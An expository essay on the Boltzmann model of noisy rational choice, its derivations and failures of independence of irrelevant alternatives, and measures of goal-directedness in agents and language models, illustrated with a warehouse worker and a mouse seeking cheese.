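The physicist Edwin Jaynes showed in 1957 that the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics also follows from a rule of inference. Suppose the observer knows only that the average Q-value of the worker's choices is 7.58. Many policies have this average, including one that never waits, turning right 79 per cent of the time and left 21 per cent. But the observer has no grounds for believing that the worker never waits. Jaynes's rule is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, because this avoids assuming anything more.

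At the maximum, small shifts of probability that preserve the total and the average must leave the entropy unchanged. This requires log π(a) to equal βQ(a) plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula again. The known average determines β. An average of 7.58 gives β = 1 and an entropy of 0.83, compared with 0.52 for the worker who never waits.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list this derivation among the standard justifications of the formula. They credit its use for observed behaviour to Ziebart and colleagues, who take their constraints from what people have been seen to do. The derivation provides a starting point for an observer with one particular piece of information, not an account of how people decide. An observer who also knew how often workers stop to wait should use a different distribution.

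### The cost of working out what to do

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, assume instead that deliberation is costly. An agent begins with some initial probabilities π₀ and changes them by thinking. Ortega and Braun require that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the remaining ones were, that it varies consistently with this probability, and that the costs of successive stages add up. Narrowing the field to an eighth must then cost three times as much as narrowing it to a half, because it amounts to halving three times. Only a logarithm has this property, and 1/β sets the price per unit. The agent then maximises

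Σ π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The solution is π(a) proportional to π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)). If the initial probabilities are equal, this is the Boltzmann policy. A high β means that thinking takes little effort, and the agent nearly always finds the best action.

This seems to make the agent's problem even harder, since it must now also optimise how much to think. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent doesn't have to reason about its limits. It examines options at random, remembers the best so far and stops when its time runs out. An outside observer can then describe the results with probabilities. They prove that these probabilities approach those given by the formula as the number of options examined grows, with that number in the role of β.

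The match can be poor for short searches. A worker who examines two of the three actions at random, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better will turn right with probability 0.56, wait with 0.33 and turn left with 0.11. These probabilities depend only on the ranking of the actions, so they would be the same if turning left led off the edge of a loading dock, whereas the Boltzmann policy would then almost never turn left. The two rules agree for long searches, which is unsurprising because both then choose the best action almost every time.

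In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent starts with beliefs about the payoffs and decides which questions to ask to learn more about them. It loses λ in payoff for each unit of uncertainty it removes. A loss of this form arises naturally if each yes-or-no question reduces the payoff by a fixed amount. Under the best strategy, the agent chooses a with probability proportional to P₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ), where v(a) is the true payoff of a and P₀(a) is the probability that the agent chooses a, averaged over its initial beliefs about the payoffs. So 1/λ corresponds to β in the Boltzmann policy.

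If the options look alike to the agent beforehand, the weights P₀ are all equal and the plain Boltzmann formula holds. This might describe a new worker choosing between two unfamiliar aisles. A worker who has walked the same aisles for years has strong expectations about them, so the model predicts unequal weights.

### Pitis's derivation

None of these arguments fully explains the bonus in the soft Bellman equation, which standard expected-utility theory seems to forbid. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axiom of independence implies that a lottery is worth the weighted average of its outcomes. A worker who turns right, waits or turns left with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 should therefore value the junction at 7.58, but the soft equation gives 8.41.

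Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. The surroundings impose chance on the agent, and there the average is appropriate. An agent that makes its own choice could still do something else if its estimates changed, and Pitis argues that this freedom can be worth more than any fixed lottery over the same outcomes. The derivation has five premises:

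- *Expected utility.* The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to deterministic plans, where all the randomness comes from the surroundings.
- *Dynamic consistency.* The agent ranks two plans with the same first action by what it can expect after that action.
- *Policy IIA.* The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values.
- *Value IIA.* The probability of choosing an action depends only on how much value the set of available actions would lose without it.
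- *Monotonicity.* A better action has a higher probability, and improving an action never lowers the value of the state.

Pitis also assumes that when a chance event comes before a choice, the agent averages over the event's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Given at least three actions and a discount factor below 1, these premises hold exactly when the agent follows a Boltzmann policy, adds 1/β times the policy's entropy to the value of each state, and satisfies the soft Bellman equation.

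Policy IIA and monotonicity imply the formula by Luce's argument, while value IIA implies the bonus. If we add actions one at a time and record how much value each adds, the total must be the same in any order. Pitis shows that this is possible only if an action whose removal would lose value L has probability 1 − exp(−βL). At the junction with β = 1, removing the right turn would lower the soft value by 1.09, from 8.41 to 7.31, which gives the correct probability of 0.67. Removing the left turn would lose only 0.09, and its probability is 0.09.

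The argument depends most on Value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. If a worker has several equally good routes and a state is worth the average of its Q-values, closing one route loses nothing, whether there were two or ten. The worker would have taken that route with probability 1/2 in one case and 1/10 in the other, so the probability can't be a function of the loss. Anyone who thinks a tenth equally good route adds no value will therefore reject Value IIA. They can still keep the Boltzmann formula, which depends on the other premises, and apply it to ordinary Q-values without a bonus. Pitis acknowledges that the theorem assumes choice is valuable in itself and does not explain why.

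### Red buses and paraphrases

Every version of the plain formula satisfies IIA, and the economist Gerard Debreu raised the standard objection to this property in 1960. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a train and a bus, and takes each half of the time. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. Under IIA, the odds between the train and the original bus must stay even. The odds between the two buses must also be even, so each option gets a probability of 1/3. The train's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, though it would be more natural for the train to keep its half and for each bus to get a quarter.

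A new bus would take passengers from the train if it shortened the wait or provided more seats, a case Betancourt mentions. But the bus option would then be better, and its Q-value should be higher.

Pitis gives a version for language models, in which a model must choose among eleven equally good answers. Ten are paraphrases of one another and one says something different. The Boltzmann policy gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get 91 per cent and the distinct answer gets 9 per cent. If the model had produced only one of the paraphrases, that answer and the distinct one would each get 50 per cent.

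The same problem affects systems that learn people's preferences from their choices between texts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model to such choices and then trains a language model to earn high reward. The standard reward models assume IIA, but *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows that human preferences over text violate it. The assumption does little harm when people compare two texts at a time, as they usually do, but can create perverse incentives with other kinds of question.

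In the warehouse, the way the map is drawn can cause the trouble. Suppose the left-hand and right-hand aisles are equally good for the worker, and a designer redraws the right-hand aisle as three parallel lanes, though neither the worker nor the building has changed. The soft Bellman equation then adds (log 3)/β to the value of turning right, which raises the predicted probability of a right turn from 1/2 to 3/4.

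The random-error derivation fails here because the errors for two nearly identical buses are not independent, since someone who overrates one will overrate the other. The maximum-entropy argument fails at a different point, because its result depends on what the observer counts as a separate option. Matějka and McKay's agent avoids the problem by treating options that it knows to be duplicates as one, so the probability of taking the train stays at one half. In their model, the odds stay fixed when payoffs change but not when the agent's prior beliefs change. A new option can also raise the probability of an old one, if it makes the agent investigate something it would otherwise have ignored. Random-error models cannot produce this effect.

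IIA can also fail for a group even when it holds for each member. If half of the commuters strongly prefer trains and half strongly prefer buses, adding a second bus leaves the train with about half of the passengers and splits the rest between the two buses, even though every commuter follows a Boltzmann policy. An observer who uses a mixture of policies, one for each kind of commuter, will predict this correctly.

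### Nested logit

McFadden's 1978 nested logit model groups similar options into "nests". The agent chooses a nest and then an option within it. Greene's lecture slides, *Discrete Choice Modeling*, give an example in which travellers choose between private transport (air or car) and public transport (train or bus). IIA still holds within each nest.

Within a nest, the agent chooses between options using the Boltzmann formula with parameter β. It chooses the nest itself with probability proportional to exp(μV), where V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ) is the nest's soft value and the sum is over its members. If μ = β, the result is the ordinary Boltzmann policy. If μ is smaller than β, a new option takes more of its probability from similar options and less from the others. The table shows the effect on the two examples when all the Q-values are equal.

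| μ/β | Either of the two buses | Any of the ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Boltzmann) | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The modeller has to decide which options belong together, and estimate or choose μ. Grouping is easy for buses but harder for sentences, since two answers may share a conclusion and differ in their reasons.

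### Similar paths

Paths through space have no obvious groups at all, since each one shades into its neighbours. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing the weight of each path by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

p(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / (total similarity of the path to all the available paths)

Similarity here depends on features of the paths, such as their distance from an obstacle, and decreases as those features diverge. Three nearly identical paths each have their weight divided by about three, so together they count about as much as one path.

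Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 77 people who chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group saw the same two routes plus two more of equal length on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and the new formula predicted no change from 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the other. However, the second group had only 37 people, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect of the extra routes. People also tended to prefer one of the three right-hand routes, which neither formula predicted.

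The new formula also has a computational benefit. A robot arm has too many possible paths to list, so a program sums over a sample of them, and with the Boltzmann formula its conclusions depend on which paths it happens to sample. When a robot learned from one person's demonstration of how to carry a mug past a laptop, the new formula gave more consistent results with samples of up to 100 paths. When demonstrations from all twelve participants were combined, the Boltzmann formula was more consistent. In simulations, the robot inferred preferences better when it used the formula that the simulated people followed, so the choice between the two depends on how people behave.

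### β and the scale of reward

If the warehouse starts to measure the worker's reward in seconds instead of time steps, and each step takes two seconds, every Q-value doubles. Reducing β from 1 to 0.5 then leaves βQ, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Choices therefore identify only the product of β and the scale of reward, however much data we have.

If one worker goes the wrong way less often than another, the first may be more careful, or both may be equally careful and the first may mind delays more. The data fit both explanations equally well. In Matějka and McKay's model, multiplying all the payoffs by some number has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by it, because people are more attentive when more is at stake.

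As Pitis points out, a claim about the right value of β is meaningless unless the units of reward are specified. "β = 1 per time step lost" is a definite statement about the junction, and we could test whether it holds at other junctions, but we can't compare a bare "β = 1" across studies that measure reward differently. This is relevant to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where engineers sometimes tune the scale of the learned reward separately from the parameter corresponding to 1/β. Pitis notes that only the ratio of the two matters, so a single search over that ratio is enough.

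### ε-greedy policies

The ε-greedy policy is a simpler way to add randomness. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the best action, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the available actions, including the best one. If ε = 0.3, the worker turns right with probability 0.8, waits with probability 0.1, and turns left with probability 0.1.

The ε-greedy rule also avoids zero probabilities, but it treats all mistakes alike. If the worker could also walk off the loading dock, it would be as likely to do that as to wait. The rule breaks IIA too. With all three actions available, the worker is equally likely to wait or turn left. If the right turn is removed, waiting becomes the best action and its probability rises to 0.85, against 0.15 for turning left, so the odds between them change from even to nearly 6 to 1.

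For some errors, it is realistic to assume that their frequency doesn't depend on their consequences. A person who presses the wrong button because two buttons look alike may do so just as often when the result is serious. The Boltzmann policy predicts that serious mistakes are rare, which assumes that the person has some idea of how serious they would be.

### Starting from habit

When β = 0, the plain formula makes every action equally likely, but a person who isn't thinking about the reward seldom acts uniformly at random. The anchored form replaces the uniform starting point with habitual behaviour π₀:

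π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a))

Suppose a worker at the junction has a habit of turning right with probability 0.7, waiting with probability 0.2 and turning left with probability 0.1, and a pallet now blocks the right-hand aisle. At β = 0 the worker follows the habit. At β = 1 the worker still turns right with probability 0.60 and turns left with probability only 0.23, whereas the plain formula would give the left turn 0.58. At β = 5 the left turn has probability 0.94. A large enough loss overrides any habit in the anchored form, but under the alternative mentioned earlier, where the worker acts from habit with a fixed probability and otherwise looks at the Q-values, the habitual moves continue however large the loss.

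Ortega and Braun's derivation gives the anchored form. Matějka and McKay's weights P₀ occupy the same place in the formula as π₀, but they come from the agent's beliefs and attention and need not match its past behaviour. Engineers use the formula when they train a language model to earn reward without moving too far from an existing model, which supplies π₀. The anchor can also correct for duplicate options. If the designer gives the left-hand aisle a starting probability of 1/2 and each of the three lanes on the right 1/6, redrawing the map no longer changes the prediction.

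This flexibility makes the anchored form easy to misuse. In a single state, an observer can match any stochastic policy exactly by calling it habit and setting β to 0. The observer can use the model to learn about goals only by estimating the habit separately, or by watching how behaviour changes when the consequences change, as they do when the pallet arrives.

### Describing people and designing systems

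Several separate arguments lead to the formula, which Pitis takes as a sign of its importance. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the formula as a model of people than it seems, because none of them is an observation of how people behave. Luce assumes IIA, Yellott and McFadden show which errors would produce the formula, and the remaining arguments assume that entropy is the right measure of ignorance or effort. Luce did intend IIA as a model of human choice, so it can be tested. The grid experiment counts against it where options are similar, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that people's departures from the best action are often systematic, which random noise around the optimum cannot capture.

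Still, with only one parameter, the formula connects behaviour to a goal, makes serious errors rarer than minor ones and gives every action some probability. The maximum-entropy argument makes it a sensible default when the options are distinct and the observer knows nothing about the agent's habits.

Pitis instead uses the axioms to say how a designer should make an artificial agent choose, and human behaviour is no objection to that. IIA helps the designer, who can add or remove actions without adjusting the odds between the others. The designer can also test whether a system satisfies IIA by checking whether the log odds between two fixed actions change when other actions are added or removed. Pitis advises against the plain Boltzmann formula for systems with many near-duplicate actions, such as language models.

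The designer also needs a reason to want randomness. When a system can observe the state fully and knows the consequences of its actions, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any stochastic one. Pitis proves that the reward a Boltzmann policy actually earns never falls as β rises, so by that standard the best β is infinite. Randomness can help a system explore or cope with a state it can't fully observe, but Pitis concedes that these reasons don't single out the Boltzmann formula or any particular β.

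When β is low, the soft Bellman equation may have no solution. In Pitis's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of all later rewards, and a risky action, which gives a reward of −25 and doubles that weight. Always choosing the safe action is optimal, with a total value of 20. But a Boltzmann policy gives the risky action some probability at every step, and when β is below about 0.38, the doubling outweighs the halving and the soft value grows without limit.

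## When behaviour is evidence of a goal

The Boltzmann policy predicts behaviour from a goal, but the observer first has to decide whether to assume the agent has one. So far the agent has been a worker on an errand, but suppose the cart now meets an unfamiliar machine in the aisle. If it is a delivery robot heading for a particular shelf, the cart's program should predict its route from the shelf's position and expect it to find a way around a pallet. If it is a floor scrubber that drives straight ahead and turns right at every obstacle, looking for a destination won't help the program predict its route.

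### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. We can take the physical stance and calculate what its circuits will do from the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take far too long. We can take the design stance and follow its program step by step, assuming that nothing breaks down. Or we can take the intentional stance and expect the move that would be best for a player who wants to win and has the computer's information. Dennett argues that a human opponent does best with the intentional stance, because the best chess programs are too complex even for their designers to follow.

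The calculation is the same whether or not the computer "really" has beliefs and desires. Dennett calls a thing an intentional system only in relation to the strategy someone uses to predict it, and one person can switch between strategies. Someone playing against the computer takes the intentional stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. We also take the intentional stance towards animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied mice.

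The intentional stance seldom lets us predict exactly one action. Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers* that a typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. A stochastic policy expresses this kind of prediction. Dennett also recommends assuming perfect rationality at first and revising downwards as circumstances dictate. The rationality parameter β captures this revision in a single number.

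Dennett argues that we have reason to adopt the stance only where it gives us predictive power we did not already have. He imagines treating the lectern in a lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. To apply Dennett's test to the machine in the aisle, the program needs a way to measure predictive power and something to compare it with.

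### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a "device", a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, with describing it as an "agent" that pursues a reward. A falling stone is better described as a device, because the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". A neural network that plays Go may react to each position without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

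The observer builds one mixture of devices and one of agents, and gives each mixture a prior probability of one half. If x stands for the inputs the system received and y for its actions, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

Here M_g is the probability of the actions under the mixture of agents, and M_d is their probability under the mixture of devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices respond only to their last move and the contents of the next cell, which gives 24 possible situations. The mixture learns separate action probabilities for each. Each of their agents heads for one balloon using a variant of the ε-greedy policy whose random moves exclude the best ones.

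The observer doesn't need to know ε, because the mixture averages over its possible values. Suppose one of the four moves is best at each of ten steps, and the triangle makes the best move nine times. If all values of ε are equally likely beforehand, this path has probability 1/330 under the right goal and about one in a million if every move is random.

The table shows each mixture's total logarithmic loss over the path. Each one-unit reduction in a mixture's loss multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

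| What the triangle did | Loss, devices | Loss, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Switched to another balloon on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The detour favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, even though almost half of its steps were unnecessary, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would rarely find it. The path that switches balloons favours an agent only if agents can change their goals. If every agent must keep one goal, the loss rises from 30.3 to 92.1 and the device description has the lower loss. An observer who assumes that goals never change may therefore mistake a person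 for a device.

For the random path, the posterior probability of a device is 0.92, but that doesn't mean the device description is good. Guessing each move with probability 1/4 would give a loss of 138.6, lower than either mixture's. As with the two shelves earlier, the probabilities have to add up to 1, so one can be high even when both descriptions are poor.

The result also depends on which goals and devices the observer includes in the mixtures. The list of goals contains only balloons, so the wall-following triangle's behaviour cannot be explained by a goal of avoiding walls. A rich enough set of devices would include programs that plan towards a goal, and agents would lose most of their advantage. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices that take a long time to compute. But the comparison does not penalise agents for the computation their planning takes, so everything may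 then start to look like an agent. They therefore suggest a further penalty on agents. They accept that the result depends on the observer's choices and call the posterior a subjective probability.

### Every behaviour is optimal for some goal

Adding more goals would not remove the need for judgement. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that for every deterministic policy, some combination of goal and beliefs makes it the only optimal policy. We can construct one by assuming the system believes that any departure from the policy would permanently destroy its chance of success. The scrubber then turns right at each wall because it "believes" that turning left would make success impossible.

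McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem" and present it as a challenge for tests like the one with the balloons. Every deterministic system is optimal for some goal, so optimality alone is not evidence that a system is an agent. The system has to succeed at one of a limited set of goals that the observer chose without looking at its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explanations like the scrubber's fear of left turns are rarely if ever useful, but their framework cannot rank one attribution above another.

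### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with chance instead of with a set of devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a goal in the form of a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, they take the policy with the highest entropy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these are the Boltzmann policies for U, with one value of β for each level of success. The measure is the improvement over random guessing of whichever Boltzmann policy best predicts the actual policy π:

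MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, sees cheese at one end and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Under a Boltzmann policy, the odds of moving towards the cheese are exp(2β) to 1. The mouse's odds are 4 to 1, so the best-fitting β is (log 4)/2, or log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under this policy is

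0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A coin toss gives log ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese fits β = ∞. Its choices have a log probability of 0, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69.

We can read the score as the average evidence per choice. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 16 trials out of 20, the record is exp(20 × 0.193), or about 47, times as probable under the Boltzmann policy as under a coin toss. Because the score adds up over decisions, larger problems allow higher scores, so we can't directly compare a score from a long maze with one from a single choice.

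Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged, whereas with a fixed β the score would change. With β = 1, the choices of the mouse that always goes to the cheese have an average log probability of −0.13, and doubling the utilities raises this to −0.018, although the mouse behaves as before.

If the agent's actions cannot affect the goal, the score is zero. Suppose someone gives the mouse cheese half the time, whatever it does. All policies then achieve the same average utility, and the one with the highest entropy is uniformly random, so it predicts the mouse's actions no better than chance. The lectern also scores zero, because it has only one action and there is nothing to predict.

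A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19. The best-fitting β is now −log 2, and a negative β favours worse actions. Such regular avoidance is as unlikely to be an accident as regular pursuit, and it serves the opposite goal of not getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can separate the two cases by giving the score a minus sign whenever the agent does worse than chance.

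A high MEG score means that a goal predicts the behaviour well, but a rule without a goal may predict it equally well, because MEG compares the goal only with chance. For example, a thermostat that never fails gets the maximum score for keeping the room near the set temperature, although a one-line rule predicts its behaviour just as well. The agent-or-device posterior avoids this problem.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal beyond a cliff while the wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it covered four squares along each of two edges. Reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it, because more policies would get there.

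An observer may not know the goal, so MacDermott and colleagues also used a program to search for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. The scores stayed between 32 and 36 however large the target was. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so its behaviour also fitted a narrower goal. The search uses a neural network and can miss the best utility function, so its scores are only lower bounds. When the target was a single square, it found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward.

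The scores fell sharply when the agent made random errors. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 scored 2.4 for the true reward, but 26.1 for the best utility function the program could find. One likely reason is that an ε-greedy agent, unlike a Boltzmann policy, is as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless mistake. If so, an agent may score low because it makes different kinds of errors from those the measure assumes, rather than because it lacks the goal.

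### Is the score in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections vary the mouse example. They argue that if there is no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting it, so random wandering counts as optimal pursuit. They make a similar point about a "cheese-craving stone" that cannot move, and about a mouse that wants to enter a black hole which will swallow it whichever way it turns.

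MEG is zero in all these cases, provided the utility depends only on the final outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that where there is no cheese, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a measure of evidence, which should be zero when no behaviour could count for or against a goal. The black hole case is less clear, because if the utility also depended on the route, the mouse's choices would matter and the score could be positive.

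It is harder to separate wanting a goal from being able to reach it. A hungry mouse that can neither see nor smell the cheese has to guess, so it scores zero, just like a mouse with no interest in cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a partial remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure an agent's abilities in controlled tests, then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

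It is also hard to decide how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or to keep for later, or it may just want to stop being hungry. These are different utility functions that all predict the same move in the corridor. An experimenter can separate some of them by changing the situation, for instance by swapping the cheese for bread, but there is always a finer distinction left to test. For prediction, the observer can ignore distinctions that don't affect the forecast. The cart needs to predict which aisle the other machine will enter, and it makes no difference whether that machine's goal is a particular box or any box from that shelf.

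An agent's MEG score also depends on its environment. MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG covers only the situations an agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them to different places. Measuring MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a recording of past behaviour is not enough. MEG also treats the environment as fixed. Rajcic and Søgaard instead put two mice in the grid, each able to watch the other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and its rival has to work out which. The computation needed for such cases grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

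In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of agency depends on choices the observer makes. To decide whether something is an agent, they say, we have to choose where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes of its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting. A person with a stick can be one system or two. We can even say that a broken thermostat, which sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens, has the goal of doing so. They suggest that predictive power could help us make these choices.

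Dennett answered a similar charge in 1981. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the particles alone. They would not need the intentional stance. This seems to make our beliefs and desires depend on the observer's limitations. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the effect on the market is practically the same. Dennett held that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that the facts about its success are "perfectly objective".

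The same applies to the scores. Anyone who uses the same cheese, utilities, corridor and comparison with chance will get 0.19. Without those specifications, "the mouse is 0.19 goal-directed" has no definite meaning, just as a value of β has none without the units of reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends formal measures on the grounds that they make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Rajcic and Søgaard do not call the measures fundamentally misguided, but they ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and to use the measures only in suitable settings.

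But the score is uninformative if the utility function can depend directly on the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum. This is McGregor and colleagues' theorem in another form. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goal-directedness with respect to variables outside the agent, such as its position in a grid, and advise against using the text a language model writes. A low score isn't proof that a system has no goal, because the utility function may leave out the variable that the agent cares about.

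### Looking inside the system

Some researchers object to relying on behaviour at all. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls it circular to make behaviour the marker of agency, because behaviour can easily mislead us about what is going on inside a system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose checking whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs.

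In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) start with behaviour but go on to examine the system's internals. They score a policy with a likelihood ratio, for example the probability of getting that policy by choosing a reward at random and taking a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. They therefore don't have to specify a particular goal. They estimate the ratio by training a classifier on policies of both kinds. In small decision problems, the most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which more goal-directed policies did less.

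For the language model LLaMA-2-7B, they instead trained a classifier on the network's internal activity. The classifier learned to distinguish versions of the model trained on one or ten tokens of each text from versions trained on every token, and it still worked on a second set of mathematics problems. They treat training on fewer tokens as analogous to pursuing a distant reward. This analogy is the weak point, because the classifier may be detecting the training method rather than a goal.

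Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace in a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and tested whether a classifier could identify from the weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They attribute this to the many ways networks can implement the same goal. However, the experiment used raw weights, so it is weaker evidence about methods that use a network's activity while it runs.

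Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids to a goal square, with the whole grid in view. On average, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

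The model also showed signs of pursuing something other than the stated goal. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its walks, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who measured only how well the goal square predicted the model's moves would have attributed these moves to random error.

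Next they trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurred but usually put the model and its goal close to their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be a worker who misreads a label and walks confidently to the wrong shelf. The worker's steps look like noise if we judge them by where the goods really are, but they make sense given what the worker believes.

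The 58 per cent figure is suggestive but not conclusive. Across all moves, 82 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed maps, against 87 per cent on the real grids, so the reconstructed maps predicted the model's moves slightly less well. A blurred map may also make some wrong moves look right by chance. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity to shift the apparent position of the model or its goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. So they can read something like a map from the model's activity, but they have not shown that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

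*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) returns to behaviour as a way to decide how much oversight an AI system needs. It scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria: purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence. It then converts the total into one of five levels, which are thresholds for governance, not descriptions of what the system really is. A regulator might find the total useful, but it doesn't specify a goal, so the cart could not use it to predict which aisle the other machine will enter.

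## Inferring goals when people's errors are systematic

To predict which aisle another machine or person will enter, the cart's program needs a particular goal. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for one by running a stochastic policy backwards. It uses the observed actions to update the probability of each reward function R, just as the program did with the two shelves:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × product of π(a | s, R) over the observed steps

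The candidates can now be any reward functions, such as a thousand different weightings of speed, effort and safety. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's original method from 2000 did not use probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a search for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour earns more than every alternative by a margin. Most later methods assume a Boltzmann policy.

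Even with the right policy, several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under the soft Bellman equation, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number attached to each state. Suppose we add a bonus of 5 for entering a side room and a penalty of 5 for leaving it. If the worker's trips start and end elsewhere and γ is 1, every trip keeps the same total, so the worker behaves the same way. The ambiguity becomes harmful when someone builds a second exit to which the inferred penalty doesn't apply.

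A wrong model of people's errors can do more damage. Suppose a worker can take a break on a nearby bench, worth 1, or in a canteen further on, worth 3 after subtracting the effort of the walk. The worker is short-sighted, considers only what is close by, and picks the bench. An observer gives equal prior probability to the truth and to its reverse, in which the bench is worth 3 and the canteen 1. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 2,

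P(bench | truth) = e² / (e² + e⁶) ≈ 0.018

P(bench | reverse) = e⁶ / (e² + e⁶) ≈ 0.982

One choice therefore makes the false hypothesis 98 per cent probable. With β = 0.2 the two likelihoods are 0.40 and 0.60, and the false hypothesis is only 60 per cent probable. But the lower β just delays the mistake, because ten visits to the bench at β = 0.2 are as much evidence as one visit at β = 2.

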